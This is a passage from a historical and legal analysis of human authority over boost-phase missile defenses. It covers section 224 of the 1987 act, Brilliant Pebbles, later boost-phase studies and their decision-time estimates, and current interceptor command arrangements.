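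The second argument seems stronger against standing authorizations than against short ones. An authorization that lasts a few hours, names the launch areas and responds to a particular confrontation looks like a conditional decision to fire, much like the orders commanders give to air defense crews. A standing authorization looks more like the automatic system that Congress was trying to prevent. But the section does not distinguish between the two, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the short one is legal.

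| Arrangement | Result under section 224 |
|---|---|
| President releases the defense after missiles rise; computers choose all targets | Allowed, on the better reading |
| Duty officer does the same under advance authority from the president | Allowed, if an officer is an "appropriate" authority |
| Commander releases the defense hours ahead in a crisis; computers detect the attack | Unsettled |
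| Standing rule lets computers fire on detecting a fourth missile | Probably prohibited |
| Computers open fire unless a person stops them | Prohibited |
| Computers open fire on warheads in midcourse | Not covered |

The decision must come from "an appropriate level of authority," which the act does not define. That authority need not be the president. In the preceding section, 223, Congress required "the President" to determine and certify that any transfer of SDI technology to the Soviet Union served the national interest, but section 224 does not name him. The drafters may have accepted that he could not be reached in time.

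This leaves delegation to the executive branch. Eisenhower's 1956 arrangement for air defense, in which officers judged each attack under authority he had given in advance, would have satisfied a similar rule. The Office of Technology Assessment thought SDI's operators would probably need the authority to release weapons themselves, while SDIO described a commander who would ask for that authority. Both arrangements would comply with the law, but they would place the decision with people of very different rank and experience.

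An attack on the command system raises the same issue. SDIO intended regional operations centers to take over, under procedures written in advance, if the main command center could not function. The people in a regional center would then have whatever authority those procedures gave them. Section 224 would allow this if their level of authority was still "appropriate," a word that might be interpreted broadly in a war.

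Because the law requires a human decision to fire, a satellite that loses contact with the ground before receiving an order must hold its fire, and an enemy who can block the order can disable that part of the defense. A system designed to fire under prior authorization when it loses contact would avoid this weakness but would probably break the law. The link from the person to the satellites is therefore as important as the interceptors. The Heritage Foundation paper recommended using several kinds of transmitter, including lasers and radio, so that no single form of jamming would cut the link.

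Congress included no means of checking compliance with section 224. Under section 223, the president had to certify a technology transfer to Congress at least 15 days beforehand. Under section 227, the secretary of defense had to submit the contract for the research center and wait 30 days. Section 224 required no certificate or waiting period and named no penalty, so an agency could decide that its design complied without showing anyone why.

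The sentence still appears in a compilation of the act as amended through January 2011, although Congress had by then repealed section 222 and rewritten section 223 to refer to Russia. How far section 224 applies to Golden Dome depends on what its designers build.

### When the person accepts the machine's judgment

A design could meet every requirement of section 224 and still leave the person little to decide. On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. Two weeks later an article in the Los Angeles Times (1988) drew a lesson for strategic defense from the shootdown. It claimed that the ship's computers had classified the Airbus as probably hostile and that the captain had simply accepted the classification. The disaster happened even with a man in the loop, the article argued, and a space-based defense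 would rely on the same kind of data.

The Navy's investigation, which became public in August, undercut part of that account. It found that the ship's system had worked as designed and had shown the airliner climbing, while members of the crew reported that it was descending toward them. The crew, under stress and expecting an attack, had misread good data. For SDI, this kind of error was at least as worrying as trusting a faulty machine. The captain fired about seven minutes after the airliner took off, and an SDI operator would probably have had only about one minute to decide.

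How much a human decision reduces the risk of mistaken firing depends on how often the person rejects a false warning. Suppose the sensors and computers produce a convincing false attack once in ten years. If operators reject nine out of ten, the defense fires by mistake about once a century. If they accept whatever the display shows, it fires by mistake once in ten years, as an automatic defense would. Section 224 does not distinguish between the two cases, because a person has approved the firing in both.

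Operators are likely to do better if they have information that the computers lack. The officers of 1979 and 1980 could get it by calling the radar stations. In the boost phase the stations would have nothing to report yet, so an operator would have to rely on general knowledge, such as the state of relations with Moscow or notice of a planned test. Much of this could be gathered before a launch, but keeping it current would take staff and attention for years without an attack. Operators would also be hard to train. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that nobody could test such a defense against even 10 percent of the threat it might face, except in simulations or in war, and the same limit applies to training its operators.

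### Johnson's suit against launch on warning

Clifford Johnson, who worked with computers at Stanford University, had meanwhile tried to get the courts to rule on a similar question about offensive missiles. In the mid-1980s he sued Defense Secretary Weinberger over launch on warning, the practice of firing missiles after sensors report an attack but before any warheads land. Johnson alleged that the government could do this and that there would be so little time that computers would in effect make the decision. He argued that this took away Congress's power to declare war and unlawfully handed the president's responsibility to others.

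The trial court dismissed the case, and in 1988 the federal appeals court in San Francisco upheld the dismissal. The judges treated the claim as a political question, one that the Constitution leaves to Congress and the president. They did not decide whether the government had such a policy, how much time it would leave a president, or whether relying on computers in that way would be lawful.

Johnson's argument resembles the objection to automatic missile defense, but his claim of harm was stronger because a mistaken launch of nuclear missiles could kill millions. He had to rely on the Constitution, while a person who sued over a boost-phase defense after December 1987 could also cite section 224, giving a judge a statute to compare with the design. That would answer one reason for dismissal, though perhaps only one. The plaintiff would still have to show a personal injury from a system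 that might exist only as a design, and would probably need classified documents to prove what the computers could do. Section 224 also does not give private citizens a right to sue.

Congress therefore had to enforce the rule. It could question SDIO at hearings and refuse to pay for a design that broke the rule. To do that, its members would have needed to know which "operational modes" SDIO had in mind and who could select them.

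## 1988–1993: interceptors that choose their own targets after release

When Reagan signed section 224 in December 1987, SDIO planned to keep its space-based interceptors in carrier satellites, which engineers called garages. Each garage would hold about ten interceptors, so one Soviet antisatellite weapon could destroy them all. *The Rise and Fall of Brilliant Pebbles* (Baucom 2004) describes how SDIO replaced this design over the next two years with thousands of separate interceptors, each with its own sensors and computer.

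Cost pushed SDIO in the same direction. In October 1988 Pentagon officials told Congress they had halved the number of garages to 150 and cut the price of the first phase from $115 billion to $69 billion. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Panels Skeptical of $46-Billion Cut in Early Phase of ‘Star Wars’*, lawmakers doubted the figures and worried that the plan relied too heavily on a few surveillance satellites. Designers had saved money partly by moving most of the sensing and fire control from the garages to 18 tracking satellites in higher orbits. Lieutenant General George Monahan, who succeeded Abrahamson as SDIO's director in 1989, called those satellites "fat, juicy targets."

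GAO's *Stable Design and Adequate Testing Must Precede Decision to Deploy* (1990) describes the chain of control in this design. A warning satellite would detect the missiles, help alert national leaders and pass its data to the tracking satellites, which would send the interceptors instructions on where to fly. A command center on the ground would direct the battle. By breaking one link in this chain, the Soviets could make undamaged interceptors useless.

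Lowell Wood, a physicist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, proposed doing without the chain. He thought engineers could build an interceptor of 1.5 to 2.5 kg largely from commercial electronics, such as video camera parts, and that mass production could reduce its price to $100,000. He considered 7,000 a reasonable number to put in orbit. In March 1988 he told a Washington conference that each interceptor would carry enough battle strategy in its computer to do its job "with no external supervision or coaching." He named the weapon Brilliant Pebbles, in contrast to earlier homing interceptors known as smart rocks.

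SDIO adopted the idea in January 1990. Time reported that year that the Pentagon expected to put 4,614 pebbles in orbit and to pay $55 billion rather than $69 billion for the first phase.

### From a plume to a collision

A pebble would orbit at about 400 km inside a "life jacket," a casing that supplied power, cooled the infrared sensor and carried the radio. It would watch the Earth below for the heat of rocket engines. The sun could blind some of its sensors.

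After detecting a missile, the pebble would track it for some seconds to determine its origin, type and destination. It would also label each missile so that it could follow many at once. Engineers called the problem of keeping the missiles distinct "correlation", and SDIO's contractors were still working on it in 1992.

The pebble would then choose a target based on its sensor data and the known positions of nearby pebbles. The pebbles would exchange messages to divide up the missiles. If 50 pebbles could reach 50 missiles and each picked a target at random, about 18 missiles would escape even if every pebble hit, because some pebbles would choose the same target. With random choices, reducing the escapes to two or three would take about 150 pebbles. Fifty pebbles that coordinated their targets could hit all 50 missiles.

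Sometimes, though, two pebbles should attack the same missile. SDIO's simulations typically gave each shot an 80 or 90 percent chance of success. In its later review of the pebbles, GAO noted that a shot with five steps, each 90 percent reliable, succeeds only 59 percent of the time. At that rate, one pebble per missile would let 41 percent of missiles through, and two would let through 17 percent. A pebble would therefore have to determine whether a neighbor's shot made its own unnecessary or the plan called for both, which it could do only if the two had given the missile the same label.

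Once committed, the pebble would shed its life jacket, fire its engine and steer into the missile.

### The human signal

SDIO left one decision in this sequence to a person, who would release the constellation before the pebbles picked every target. It said in an April 1991 fact sheet, quoted by Baucom, that pebbles would do all of this by themselves once they had "intercept authority from man-in-the-loop." This arrangement fits the more natural reading of section 224.

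The fact sheet left unclear when the person would decide. Its list of what the pebbles would do by themselves began with detecting a launch, so read literally, it allowed the person to grant authority before any missile was launched. But according to GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative* (March 1992), SDIO's simulations included the time ground controllers would take to grant authority, and the pebbles performed worse as that time grew. That delay would matter only if the order came after the launch, so SDIO probably expected to release the pebbles during an attack, without ruling out an earlier release.

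A ground station would send the order to whichever pebble was in position to receive it, and each pebble would pass it to its neighbors until the whole constellation had it. SDIO estimated that this would take a few seconds. If 1,000 pebbles were spread evenly at 400 km, neighbors would be about 760 km apart, and an order would need about 28 hops to reach the far side of the Earth. Light covers that distance in 0.07 seconds, so nearly all the time would go to receiving and repeating the message. At a tenth of a second per hop, the relay would take about three seconds.

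At the interceptor speed of 6 km/s used in earlier examples, a three-second delay shortens a pebble's reach by only 18 km. But the estimate depends on the links working during an attack. Many of the simulations assumed perfect communications, and SDIO considered both the radio link from the ground and the links between pebbles major technical challenges.

GAO described how an order to fire would spread but not how a commander would cancel one. The same relay could presumably carry a cancellation to pebbles that had not yet committed, but probably not to the others. The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization's *1990 Report to the Congress on the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1990) lists communications among the functions of the life jacket, which the pebble would drop as it began its attack. Unless the interceptor had its own receiver, nobody could call it back with the in-flight course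 corrections that the older design allowed.

A cancellation would therefore help most after a mistake involving many supposed missiles, because it would hold back the pebbles that had not yet left. If the defense had mistaken a single space launch for an attack, the first pebble would already be on its way, and one might be enough to destroy the rocket.

Jamming could also block a cancellation. If an enemy or a fault cut the relay after a release, the pebbles would stay free to fire. Designers could avoid this by making each release lapse after a minute or two unless the ground renewed it, but then anyone who could jam the signal could disable the defense.

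### What the reviewers examined

In 1989 Monahan commissioned several reviews of the concept. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government on defense, studied it in June and July, including its battle management and communications. JASON accepted that pebbles would choose targets less efficiently than a central battle manager could, so the defense would need more of them. It thought that the extra pebbles would probably cost less than the central manager, and that the defense would no longer depend on a few satellites that were hard to protect. This is a good argument for letting pebbles choose targets, but it has no bearing on who should release them.

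JASON found no technological "showstoppers" but warned that commercial parts might not survive nearby nuclear explosions and that the Soviets might find serious countermeasures. O'Dean Judd, a chief scientist in the missile defense program who helped set up the review, later said its supporters had wanted a phrase that the press could not misread as criticism.

The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the secretary of defense, reported in December 1989 that it had found no fundamental flaws. It had been asked to review the pebbles' advantages over the garages, the soundness of the technology, the risks and costs of the next phase, and the flight tests. None of these topics specifically concerned the people who would command the pebbles.

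Robert Everett, who led that review, had also chaired the Defense Science Board panel that produced the *Report of the Strategic Defense Milestone Panel* (1988). The panel wanted SDIO to give priority to sensors, processing and communications that could show "what is actually going on" in an attack. An official deciding whether to release a defense needs this information, but the pebbles seemed to reduce the need for some of the satellites that would supply it. A Pentagon study in autumn 1989 recommended keeping the warning satellites because the interceptors' own sensors could not provide all the same data. In April 1990, however, Monahan told Congress that the first phase might not need the warning and tracking satellites, or might need less from them. By May, SDIO officials were saying that both would stay.

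Dropping the satellites would have left the pebbles as the only sensors covering the first minutes of an attack, so a fault that gave them false readings would also have misled the person asked to release them.

In July 1990 GAO found that SDIO had no plans to test the whole system in real time, with prototype hardware and people making decisions, before the president's 1993 decision on whether to deploy it. Such tests were important according to studies that SDIO had paid for. GAO recommended that Congress withhold money for full-scale development of any part of the first phase until SDIO had run the tests.

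SDIO studied human decisions separately. In 1990 it began experiments with a model command center where people practiced confirming an attack, assessing it, choosing a course of action and controlling sensors and weapons. It also ran war games on command and control at its test facility in Colorado. These exercises could show how people behave in front of a display, but not whether the display would be accurate or whether a real constellation would receive their order in time.

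By March 1992 SDIO was assuming in its simulations that the pebbles would receive "timely weapons release authority." GAO listed this among the assumptions that only testing could check. Some of the others were very favorable. The director of one SDIO study said its simulations had pebbles find, track and hit targets perfectly, so the results were the best anyone could expect. SDIO acknowledged that the results for slower releases would strongly affect the design of the battle management system.

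### What Space Command asked for

US Space Command, the military command that would have operated the defense, gave SDIO eight issues to resolve through testing. One was "responsiveness to command and weapon system control," which required the system to support "timely and effective decision processes" in peacetime and at every level of war, and to respond to "valid direction and authority." Another was security, meaning that nobody should be able to penetrate or exploit the system's essential functions.

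Space Command therefore wanted its commanders to be able to direct the defense on an ordinary day as well as in a crisis. The word "valid" implies that the pebbles would have to recognize a genuine order, which is important when a single message, passed from one pebble to the next, can release a thousand weapons.

In the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization's summary of the requirement, Space Command did not specify how many seconds counted as timely or ask that a commander be able to cancel a release or forbid an attack on a particular target. It may have put such details in its concept of operations, a separate document on tactics and procedures. An engineer working from the summary alone could have met the requirement with a single switch that turned the defense on.

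### A launch without a crisis

In January 1991 President George H. W. Bush redirected SDI from blunting a massive Soviet attack to protecting the United States, its allies and its forces abroad against limited strikes, including accidental and unauthorized launches. Henry Cooper, who had replaced Monahan as director, had urged the change in a March 1990 review, arguing that unrest in the Soviet Union and the spread of missiles made small attacks more likely. SDIO called the new plan Global Protection Against Limited Strikes, or GPALS, and cut the number of pebbles to about 1,000.

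The new aim made it harder to decide when to release the defense, because an accidental launch can come without a crisis. A defense released only at a higher alert level will probably not be ready for such a launch. If commanders leave it released in peacetime, its computers have to assess every rocket that anyone launches, with nobody checking.

SDIO required the pebbles to watch the whole globe continuously, so they would not have to wait for an alert before looking for launches. A person would release them when needed. SDIO assumed this release would be timely, which implies that someone with the authority to order it would be on duty at a console at all times. GAO did not identify this person or say how long the decision would take.

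The small scale of the attack helps. The table estimates how many of 1,000 evenly spread pebbles could still reach a single missile, with the earlier assumptions of 6 km/s and 60 seconds for detection and tracking:

| Time taken to decide | Pebbles within reach, 240 s burn | Pebbles within reach, 180 s burn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| 30 s | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| 60 s | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| 120 s | 0.7 | 0 |

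Acceleration and the descent from orbit would lower these numbers. Even so, an official could probably take half a minute to decide whether to fire on one slow-burning missile and still have several pebbles able to hit it. A limited mission could therefore leave some time for a human decision, if the official was ready to make it.

Firing later in a missile's flight would also have given officials more time. Cooper wanted the pebbles to attack warheads in midcourse as well, and a study for SDIO recommended this in March 1991. *Update 1989-90 Brilliant Pebbles Studies!* (2019), which Cooper wrote for High Frontier, a group that promotes space-based defenses, says that 1,000 pebbles would have had over a hundred chances to intercept a North Korean intercontinental missile between its boost phase and reentry. That would give an official many minutes to decide. But Cooper had called telling warheads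 from decoys in midcourse "a very difficult problem," and Wood had limited his pebbles to the early part of the flight to avoid it.

Leaving the pebbles released at all times would remove the human delay. At the rate Latham gave in 1984, about 500 launches a year, they would have to classify more than one launch a day. A defense against accidental launches could not ignore single missiles, as the fourth-missile rule did. If the pebbles misclassified one launch in 1,000, they would fire by mistake about once every two years.

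One argument for permanent release still holds, because a mistaken shot usually destroys a rocket, while a missed missile can destroy a city. Suppose that an accidental launch happens once a century, that a human decision comes too late half the time, and that the missile kills 500,000 people when it gets through. Waiting for a person would then lead to an average of 2,500 deaths a year. Permanent release would cause more deaths than it prevented if more than about one mistaken shot in 12,000 led to a nuclear war that killed 60 million people, the toll the Union of Concerned Scientists had feared. Nobody could measure a risk that small, and nobody knew how often accidental launches would happen. SDIO kept the human release, and section 224 would probably have ruled out a standing authorization anyway.

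### How the program ended

Congress preferred a ground-based defense. The Missile Defense Act, which became law in November 1991, set a goal of deploying interceptors at a single site by 1996, within the limits of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which banned space-based weapons like the pebbles. Congress paid for more research on the pebbles but excluded them from the initial plan. Ground-based interceptors would also have left more time to respond to an accidental launch, except one from a submarine near the coast.

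The act did not settle the pebbles' future. In February 1992, in another report titled *Strategic Defense Initiative* (1992), GAO warned that SDIO would waste money if it built the links for space-based interceptors and never deployed the interceptors, but would face a costly redesign if it left the links out and needed them later. Those links would presumably include the one carrying the release order.

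Cooper kept spending on the pebbles. On April 9, 1992, Sam Nunn, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, accused SDIO at a hearing of spending too much on space-based weapons that could not be ready by 1996. In the disputes that Baucom recounts, opponents mostly argued about the cost, the treaty and placing weapons in space, and seldom about the question that had troubled Tsongas and Biden.

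The Clinton administration ended the program in early 1993. High Frontier blames arms control advocates and quotes the new defense secretary, Les Aspin, as boasting that he "took the stars out of Star Wars." SDIO had scheduled tests of prototype pebbles until about January 1997. It had expected the results to replace the assumptions in its simulations, including how quickly a person could release the pebbles.

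## 1993–2024: boost-phase studies and the crews who can fire today's defenses

After Brilliant Pebbles ended in 1993, the United States worked mainly on defenses against shorter-range missiles. Interest in boost-phase defense of the American homeland returned after North Korea fired a three-stage rocket in August 1998 and the Bush administration withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Planners were now considering an attack by a handful of missiles from North Korea or Iran, so they could put interceptors on ships or on land nearby. The smaller attack weakened one reason for automatic firing, since an officer could approve three or four shots individually, but the boost phase was no longer than before.

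### The seconds each study allowed

The American Physical Society released its study in July 2003, and Barton, Falcone and colleagues published a revised version, *Boost-Phase Intercept Systems for National Missile Defense*, in 2004. They assumed that a liquid-fuel missile burns for 240 seconds and a solid-fuel missile for 170. According to Williams and Dahlgren, they allowed 65 seconds to detect and track the liquid-fuel missile and 45 seconds for the solid-fuel one, which climbs through the clouds sooner. *APS Study Points to Severe Limits on Boost-Phase Missile Defense* (Physics Today, 2003) reported that the interceptor would then have less than 170 seconds to reach a liquid-fuel missile and less than 120 to reach a solid-fuel one. Those figures are consistent with a hit about five seconds before burnout and no time set aside for a decision. The defense could fire only once, with either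 a single interceptor or a salvo.

Barton and colleagues defined decision time as any delay beyond that minimum. It had to cover communication between parts of the system and uncertainty about the attacking missile, as well as human thought, so if their calculations leave 30 seconds of decision time, an officer would have less than 30 seconds to think.

In *Alternatives for Boost-Phase Missile Defense*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office, Arthur and Samanta Roy (2004) assumed missile burn times of about 300 and 180 seconds. They thought the interceptor might launch 60 seconds after the missile, with 30 to 45 seconds for detection, 15 to 30 for tracking and none for a decision. They also tested a 90-second delay, which would leave 30 seconds for someone to decide.

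*Making Sense of Ballistic Missile Defense* (2012), a National Research Council report that Congress requested to assess boost-phase systems, assumed that liquid-fuel missiles burn for 250 seconds and solid-fuel ones for 180. It allowed 45 seconds to detect a liquid-fuel missile, 30 to detect a solid-fuel one, and 15 more to track either. It also compared two defenses using interceptors in orbit, one that fired at once and one that waited 30 seconds for a decision.

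The table gives the decision time in each case. The figures for Arthur and Samanta Roy come from subtracting their 60 seconds from the longest delay that still let the defense cover the whole country.

| Study | Missile and burn time | Detection and tracking | Interceptor speed and position | Time left to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barton and colleagues | North Korean liquid-fuel, 240 s | 65 s | 6.5 km/s, Russia or Sea of Japan | about 40 s |
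| Barton and colleagues | North Korean solid-fuel, 170 s | 45 s | 10 km/s, Russia or Sea of Japan | 30 to 40 s |
| Barton and colleagues | Iranian liquid-fuel, 240 s | 65 s | 10 km/s, Persian Gulf | about 15 s |
| Barton and colleagues | Iranian liquid-fuel, 240 s | 65 s | 6.5 km/s, Caspian Sea or Turkmenistan | about 30 s |
| Barton and colleagues | Iranian solid-fuel, 170 s | 45 s | 10 km/s, Caspian Sea plus Turkmenistan or Afghanistan | under 10 s |
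| Arthur and Samanta Roy | North Korean liquid-fuel, 300 s | 60 s | 6 km/s, ship in Sea of Japan | at least 30 s |
| Arthur and Samanta Roy | North Korean solid-fuel, 180 s | 60 s | 8 km/s, ship in Sea of Japan | little or none |
| Arthur and Samanta Roy | Iranian solid-fuel, 180 s | 60 s | 10 km/s, four sites | under 30 s |
| National Research Council | Iranian, 250 s or 180 s | 60 s or 45 s | 5 km/s, in orbit | 0 or 30 s, as an assumption |

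Williams and Dahlgren's 2022 review simulated several delays for an interceptor launched from an aircraft but did not set a decision time. Wilkening's 2004 figures allow a rough estimate of one. Satellites need 48 seconds to detect and track a liquid-fuel missile, so a 50-second delay would leave a person two seconds to decide. Airborne radar might need only 35 seconds, leaving 15. A 30-second delay would require better sensors even with no time for a decision.

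### Why the figures differ

In Barton and colleagues' analysis, a solid-fuel missile burns for 70 seconds less than a liquid-fuel one. Faster detection and tracking recover 20 of those seconds, and the interceptor has to make up the rest with speed. The North Korean solid-fuel case therefore has nearly as much decision time as the liquid-fuel one. The solid-fuel case assumes an interceptor that flies at 10 km/s, 50% faster than a typical intercontinental missile.

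Such an interceptor might be impractical. Williams and Dahlgren note that Barton and colleagues' version would weigh 65,600 kg, nearly twice as much as a Minuteman III, the American intercontinental missile. Arthur and Samanta Roy's interceptor of the same speed would weigh about 17,000 kg, mainly because its kill vehicle, the part that hits the missile, would weigh 30 kg, compared with 94 kg in Barton and colleagues' design. Barton and colleagues thought a kill vehicle would need to weigh 90 to 140 kg to follow an accelerating missile. If they were right, the lighter design would not provide the time that its speed suggests.

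An interceptor's location can matter more than its speed. Against a liquid-fuel missile from Iran, a 10 km/s interceptor in the Persian Gulf leaves about 15 seconds to decide, while a 6.5 km/s interceptor in the Caspian Sea or Turkmenistan leaves about 30. The slower interceptor has less distance to cover, but the United States would need permission to base it there. North Korea is small and has a coast, so a ship can get closer to a launch.

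The studies also disagreed about how late an interceptor could hit a missile. Arthur and Samanta Roy said their five-minute burn could represent a four-minute burn plus a minute in which the missile coasts before releasing its warheads. Barton and colleagues counted on almost none of that minute, because a missile could release its warheads and decoys in less than a second. They also noted that, as early as 40 seconds before it would normally burn out, a missile might already be moving fast enough to reach parts of the United States. In the Council's analysis, an interceptor protecting the western United States and Alaska had to hit a liquid-fuel North Korean missile 20 seconds before burnout and a solid-fuel one 30 seconds before.

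For the liquid-fuel missile, that leaves the interceptor 170 seconds to fly. The simple formula for reach used earlier would give a 6 km/s interceptor 1,020 km, but it ignores that a rocket launched from the surface has to build up speed and climb. The Council's simulation gave about 515 km. Losing 30 seconds of flight at full speed to a decision would shorten the interceptor's reach by another 180 km, or about a third. The Council found that even with no decision time, a ship would have to sail dangerously close to the North Korean coast to hit missiles headed for the eastern United States.

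The longer the decision to fire takes, the more interceptors a space-based defense needs in orbit. Arthur and Samanta Roy estimated that, with a 60-second delay, about 5,000 slow interceptors, flying at 2 km/s, could cover North Korea and Iran against one solid-fuel missile. With a 90-second delay, the number rose to 10,909. Barton and colleagues estimated that even with faster interceptors, defending against a single missile would take a thousand or more.

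### Who would have to hold the authority

Arthur and Samanta Roy concluded that a boost-phase system would probably have to operate automatically, because an operator might not have time to decide and, even with time, would get little additional information. They therefore expected officials to decide in advance by adopting a doctrine, such as treating any ballistic missile launched from a certain area as a threat and firing at it. They called letting a computer fire over a foreign country an important policy issue. It was also a legal issue, because section 224 of the 1987 defense act required a human decision before a boost-phase defense opened fire.

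Their point about information is partly right. Most of what an operator would want to know, such as whether a country had announced a space launch or whether war seemed near, is available before the rocket rises. But officials can only write a doctrine for situations they have imagined, and several of the Cold War's false alarms were ones nobody had imagined. In such a case, an operator might at least notice that something did not fit.

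Barton and colleagues also judged that the decision to fire would have to be almost automatic, since in most situations interceptors would have to leave within a few seconds after a large rocket launch was confirmed. The 30 and 40 seconds in the table come from the most favorable cases. Their conclusion concerned only timing. They did not study command and control or the policy questions, and they made no recommendation about who should decide.

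The Council dealt most directly with the authority to fire. It wrote that senior commanders, and ultimately the president, normally keep the right to release weapons, but that the rules should not be so rigid that they delay action until it is useless. That balance is difficult to strike in midcourse defense, and boost-phase defense leaves almost no time for it. The president or the secretary of defense would have to authorize the on-scene commander before an attack, and the crew would have to hold the authority to fire.

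The president would delegate the firing decision to a crew, but the Council expected a computer program to make most of it, with the crew essentially limited to confirming that the system "appears to be functioning properly." Civilian leaders would exercise control by choosing the program's rules.

Whether the arrangement complied with section 224 would depend largely on how engineers built the confirmation. If the system could not fire without it, the crew would be in the loop, and the arrangement might count as an affirmative human decision, though the crew would be judging whether the machine was working properly rather than whether an attack was under way. If the crew could only interrupt a launch, the arrangement would probably break the law.

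Williams and Dahlgren favored remotely piloted aircraft carrying interceptors, which need not patrol constantly and could deploy when intelligence justified a higher alert. This would give officials one more decision, whether to start the patrols in a crisis, hours or days before any launch. Like Abrahamson's 1980s plan, the design would provide no defense against an attack that came without warning.

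### Firing before anyone knows what the rocket is

A rocket carrying a satellite can look much like an intercontinental missile while its engines burn. Barton and colleagues concluded that in many cases the defense could not tell the two apart before it had to fire an interceptor, and would need to shoot at every rocket that no one had identified as harmless before launch.

In August 1998 North Korea launched a rocket that it said was meant to put a small satellite into orbit, but the attempt failed. Arthur and Samanta Roy took the launch as clear evidence that North Korea was pursuing long-range missiles, and noted that a space launcher would also be suitable as an intercontinental missile. Under the rule described by Barton and colleagues, a defense in place that year would have destroyed the rocket unless Washington had cleared the launch beforehand.

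Under the rule, people decide in advance which launches to clear, instead of judging each launch as it happens. North Korea and Iran launch far fewer large rockets than the Soviet Union did, so officials could spend days reviewing each announced launch. But they could mistakenly clear a rocket carrying a warhead, or start a crisis by refusing to clear one carrying a weather satellite.

Firing an interceptor could also cause a crisis. Barton and colleagues found that most intercepts of North Korean missiles would take place over China, hundreds of kilometers inside its border. The interceptors would have about the range of intercontinental missiles, and Chinese or Russian officers might mistake them for an attack. Biden had worried in 1984 that a mistaken firing could provoke the Soviet Union, but here even a correct firing at a North Korean missile might alarm China and Russia.

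Some people proposed firing even sooner. The Council examined a version in which sensors would see the missile leave its pad, an interceptor would head at once for a likely meeting point, and controllers would correct its course as better data arrived. The Council found that firing earlier than its own timeline was counterproductive, even with instant detection, although it might seem to let the crew decide during the flight and turn the interceptor away if the rocket proved harmless. The planned firing doctrine was to wait until the defense could estimate the missile's heading.

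The timing of a hit also matters, because a hit stops the engines but the warhead may survive and fall short of its target. Barton and colleagues estimated that keeping warheads and debris off friendly countries would sometimes require a hit within a window of 5 to 10 seconds. An officer who took 20 seconds instead of 10 to approve the shot could push the hit outside that window. A computer would have to recalculate the timing after the approval, and there might be no safe moment left.

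### Rules for the Kinetic Energy Interceptor and the Airborne Laser

The Missile Defense Agency, the Pentagon successor to the office that ran SDI, was developing two boost-phase weapons in these years. The Kinetic Energy Interceptor, begun in 2002, was a fast rocket on a mobile launcher. A unit with ten launchers would be based in the United States. In a crisis, it would fly to the region and take about three hours to set up.

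The Council wrote that the unit's commander would receive rules of engagement from a higher headquarters. When planners expected combat, those rules would have to be "Weapons Free," which the Council explained as authorization to fire. Satellites would report a launch directly to the unit, whose command and control system would then evaluate and classify the missile, launch an interceptor toward a predicted meeting point and send it corrections during the flight.

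In ordinary American air defense, "weapons free" lets a crew fire at any target it has not positively identified as friendly. That is close to Barton and colleagues' rule of shooting at every rocket not cleared in advance. According to the Council, the plan was very similar to the way Army and Navy crews already operate their tactical air and missile defenses, but those crews usually protect a base, a ship or a group of forces. The planned unit might have fired an interceptor across a border to protect American cities.

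The Council's description leaves open whether an officer would have pressed a button for each interceptor. If so, the unit would have easily satisfied section 224. If the computers could fire on their own once the order was "Weapons Free," the system would have been among the defenses that a commander releases hours ahead, whose status under section 224 is unsettled. The agency never had to answer the question. The estimated cost rose from $4.6 billion to $8.9 billion, and the government ended the program in 2009, shortly before a planned booster flight.

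The Airborne Laser was a modified Boeing 747 with a powerful chemical laser in its nose. The aircraft would fly at about 12 km, find a missile's exhaust with its own infrared sensors, and use two weaker lasers to track the missile and measure how the air distorted the beam. The main laser would then heat the missile's body for several seconds until it failed. The Council described the aircraft as identifying threats autonomously, meaning without outside sensors, but this does not establish that it could fire without the crew.

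Less is public about when the crew could fire. Like other lasers, this laser would have left more time to decide than a rocket would, at least against a single missile. Barton and colleagues did not consider engagement time a limit for it.

The laser's range would probably have determined when a crew received authority to fire. Barton and colleagues put that range at about 300 km against solid-fuel missiles, so the aircraft would have had to fly near or over hostile territory. The Council thought that clearing the enemy's air defenses beforehand could itself start a war, and that the United States would more likely use the aircraft after fighting had begun. By then a president would already have decided to fight, and an order letting crews shoot at any rising missile would be easier to justify than in peacetime, but it would come too late for the first attack. The Pentagon reduced the program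 to a research test bed, and the Council agreed with that choice.

### Who can fire the interceptors in Alaska

The United States deployed a defense against intercontinental missiles that attacks them after the boost phase. The Ground-based Midcourse Defense system, under orders to begin operating by 2004, keeps interceptors in silos at Fort Greely, Alaska, and in California. According to the National Research Council, it can wait to commit its first interceptors until different kinds of sensors have assessed the attack. Radars can therefore check what satellites have detected before the system fires, but a boost-phase defense cannot wait for that check.

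The extra time is smaller than the length of the flight suggests. A missile from Iran would take about 40 minutes to reach the United States. The Council allowed about a minute to detect and characterize the launch and 15 to 17 minutes between the release of the weapon and the hit. It concluded that only a few minutes would remain to request permission, decide and pass on the order. For a single shot at the last moment, subtraction gives more than 20 minutes. Keeping time for another shot if the first one misses would explain most of the difference:

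40 − 1 − 17 − 17 = 5 minutes

An official who accepts a lower chance of success can therefore take longer. The boost phase does not allow this choice, because there is no time for a second shot anyway.

The commander of US Northern Command, which defends North America, is generally understood to have the authority to fire these interceptors, delegated by the president and the secretary of defense. The government has not published the rules for when the commander must consult them. The Council's general account suggests that the commander would seek approval when possible, and that the rules would cover what to do when there was no time.

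Army National Guard soldiers operate the system around the clock from Colorado and Alaska. As far as public descriptions show, software matches interceptors to incoming warheads and proposes a plan, and the crew checks the tracks, reports to the commander and carries out the order to fire. The crew is in the loop, but it does not decide on its own whether the country should open fire.

Safeguard's officers needed a coded release from the president because their interceptors carried nuclear warheads. The interceptors in Alaska destroy warheads by collision, so no such requirement applies. Neither does Section 224, which covers only the boost and post-boost phases. Human control of the deployed system rests on military orders and on Pentagon policy, which the department can change by itself.

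### Directive 3000.09

The main policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems. Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter signed it in November 2012, and Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks signed a revision in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," but not that a person approve every shot.

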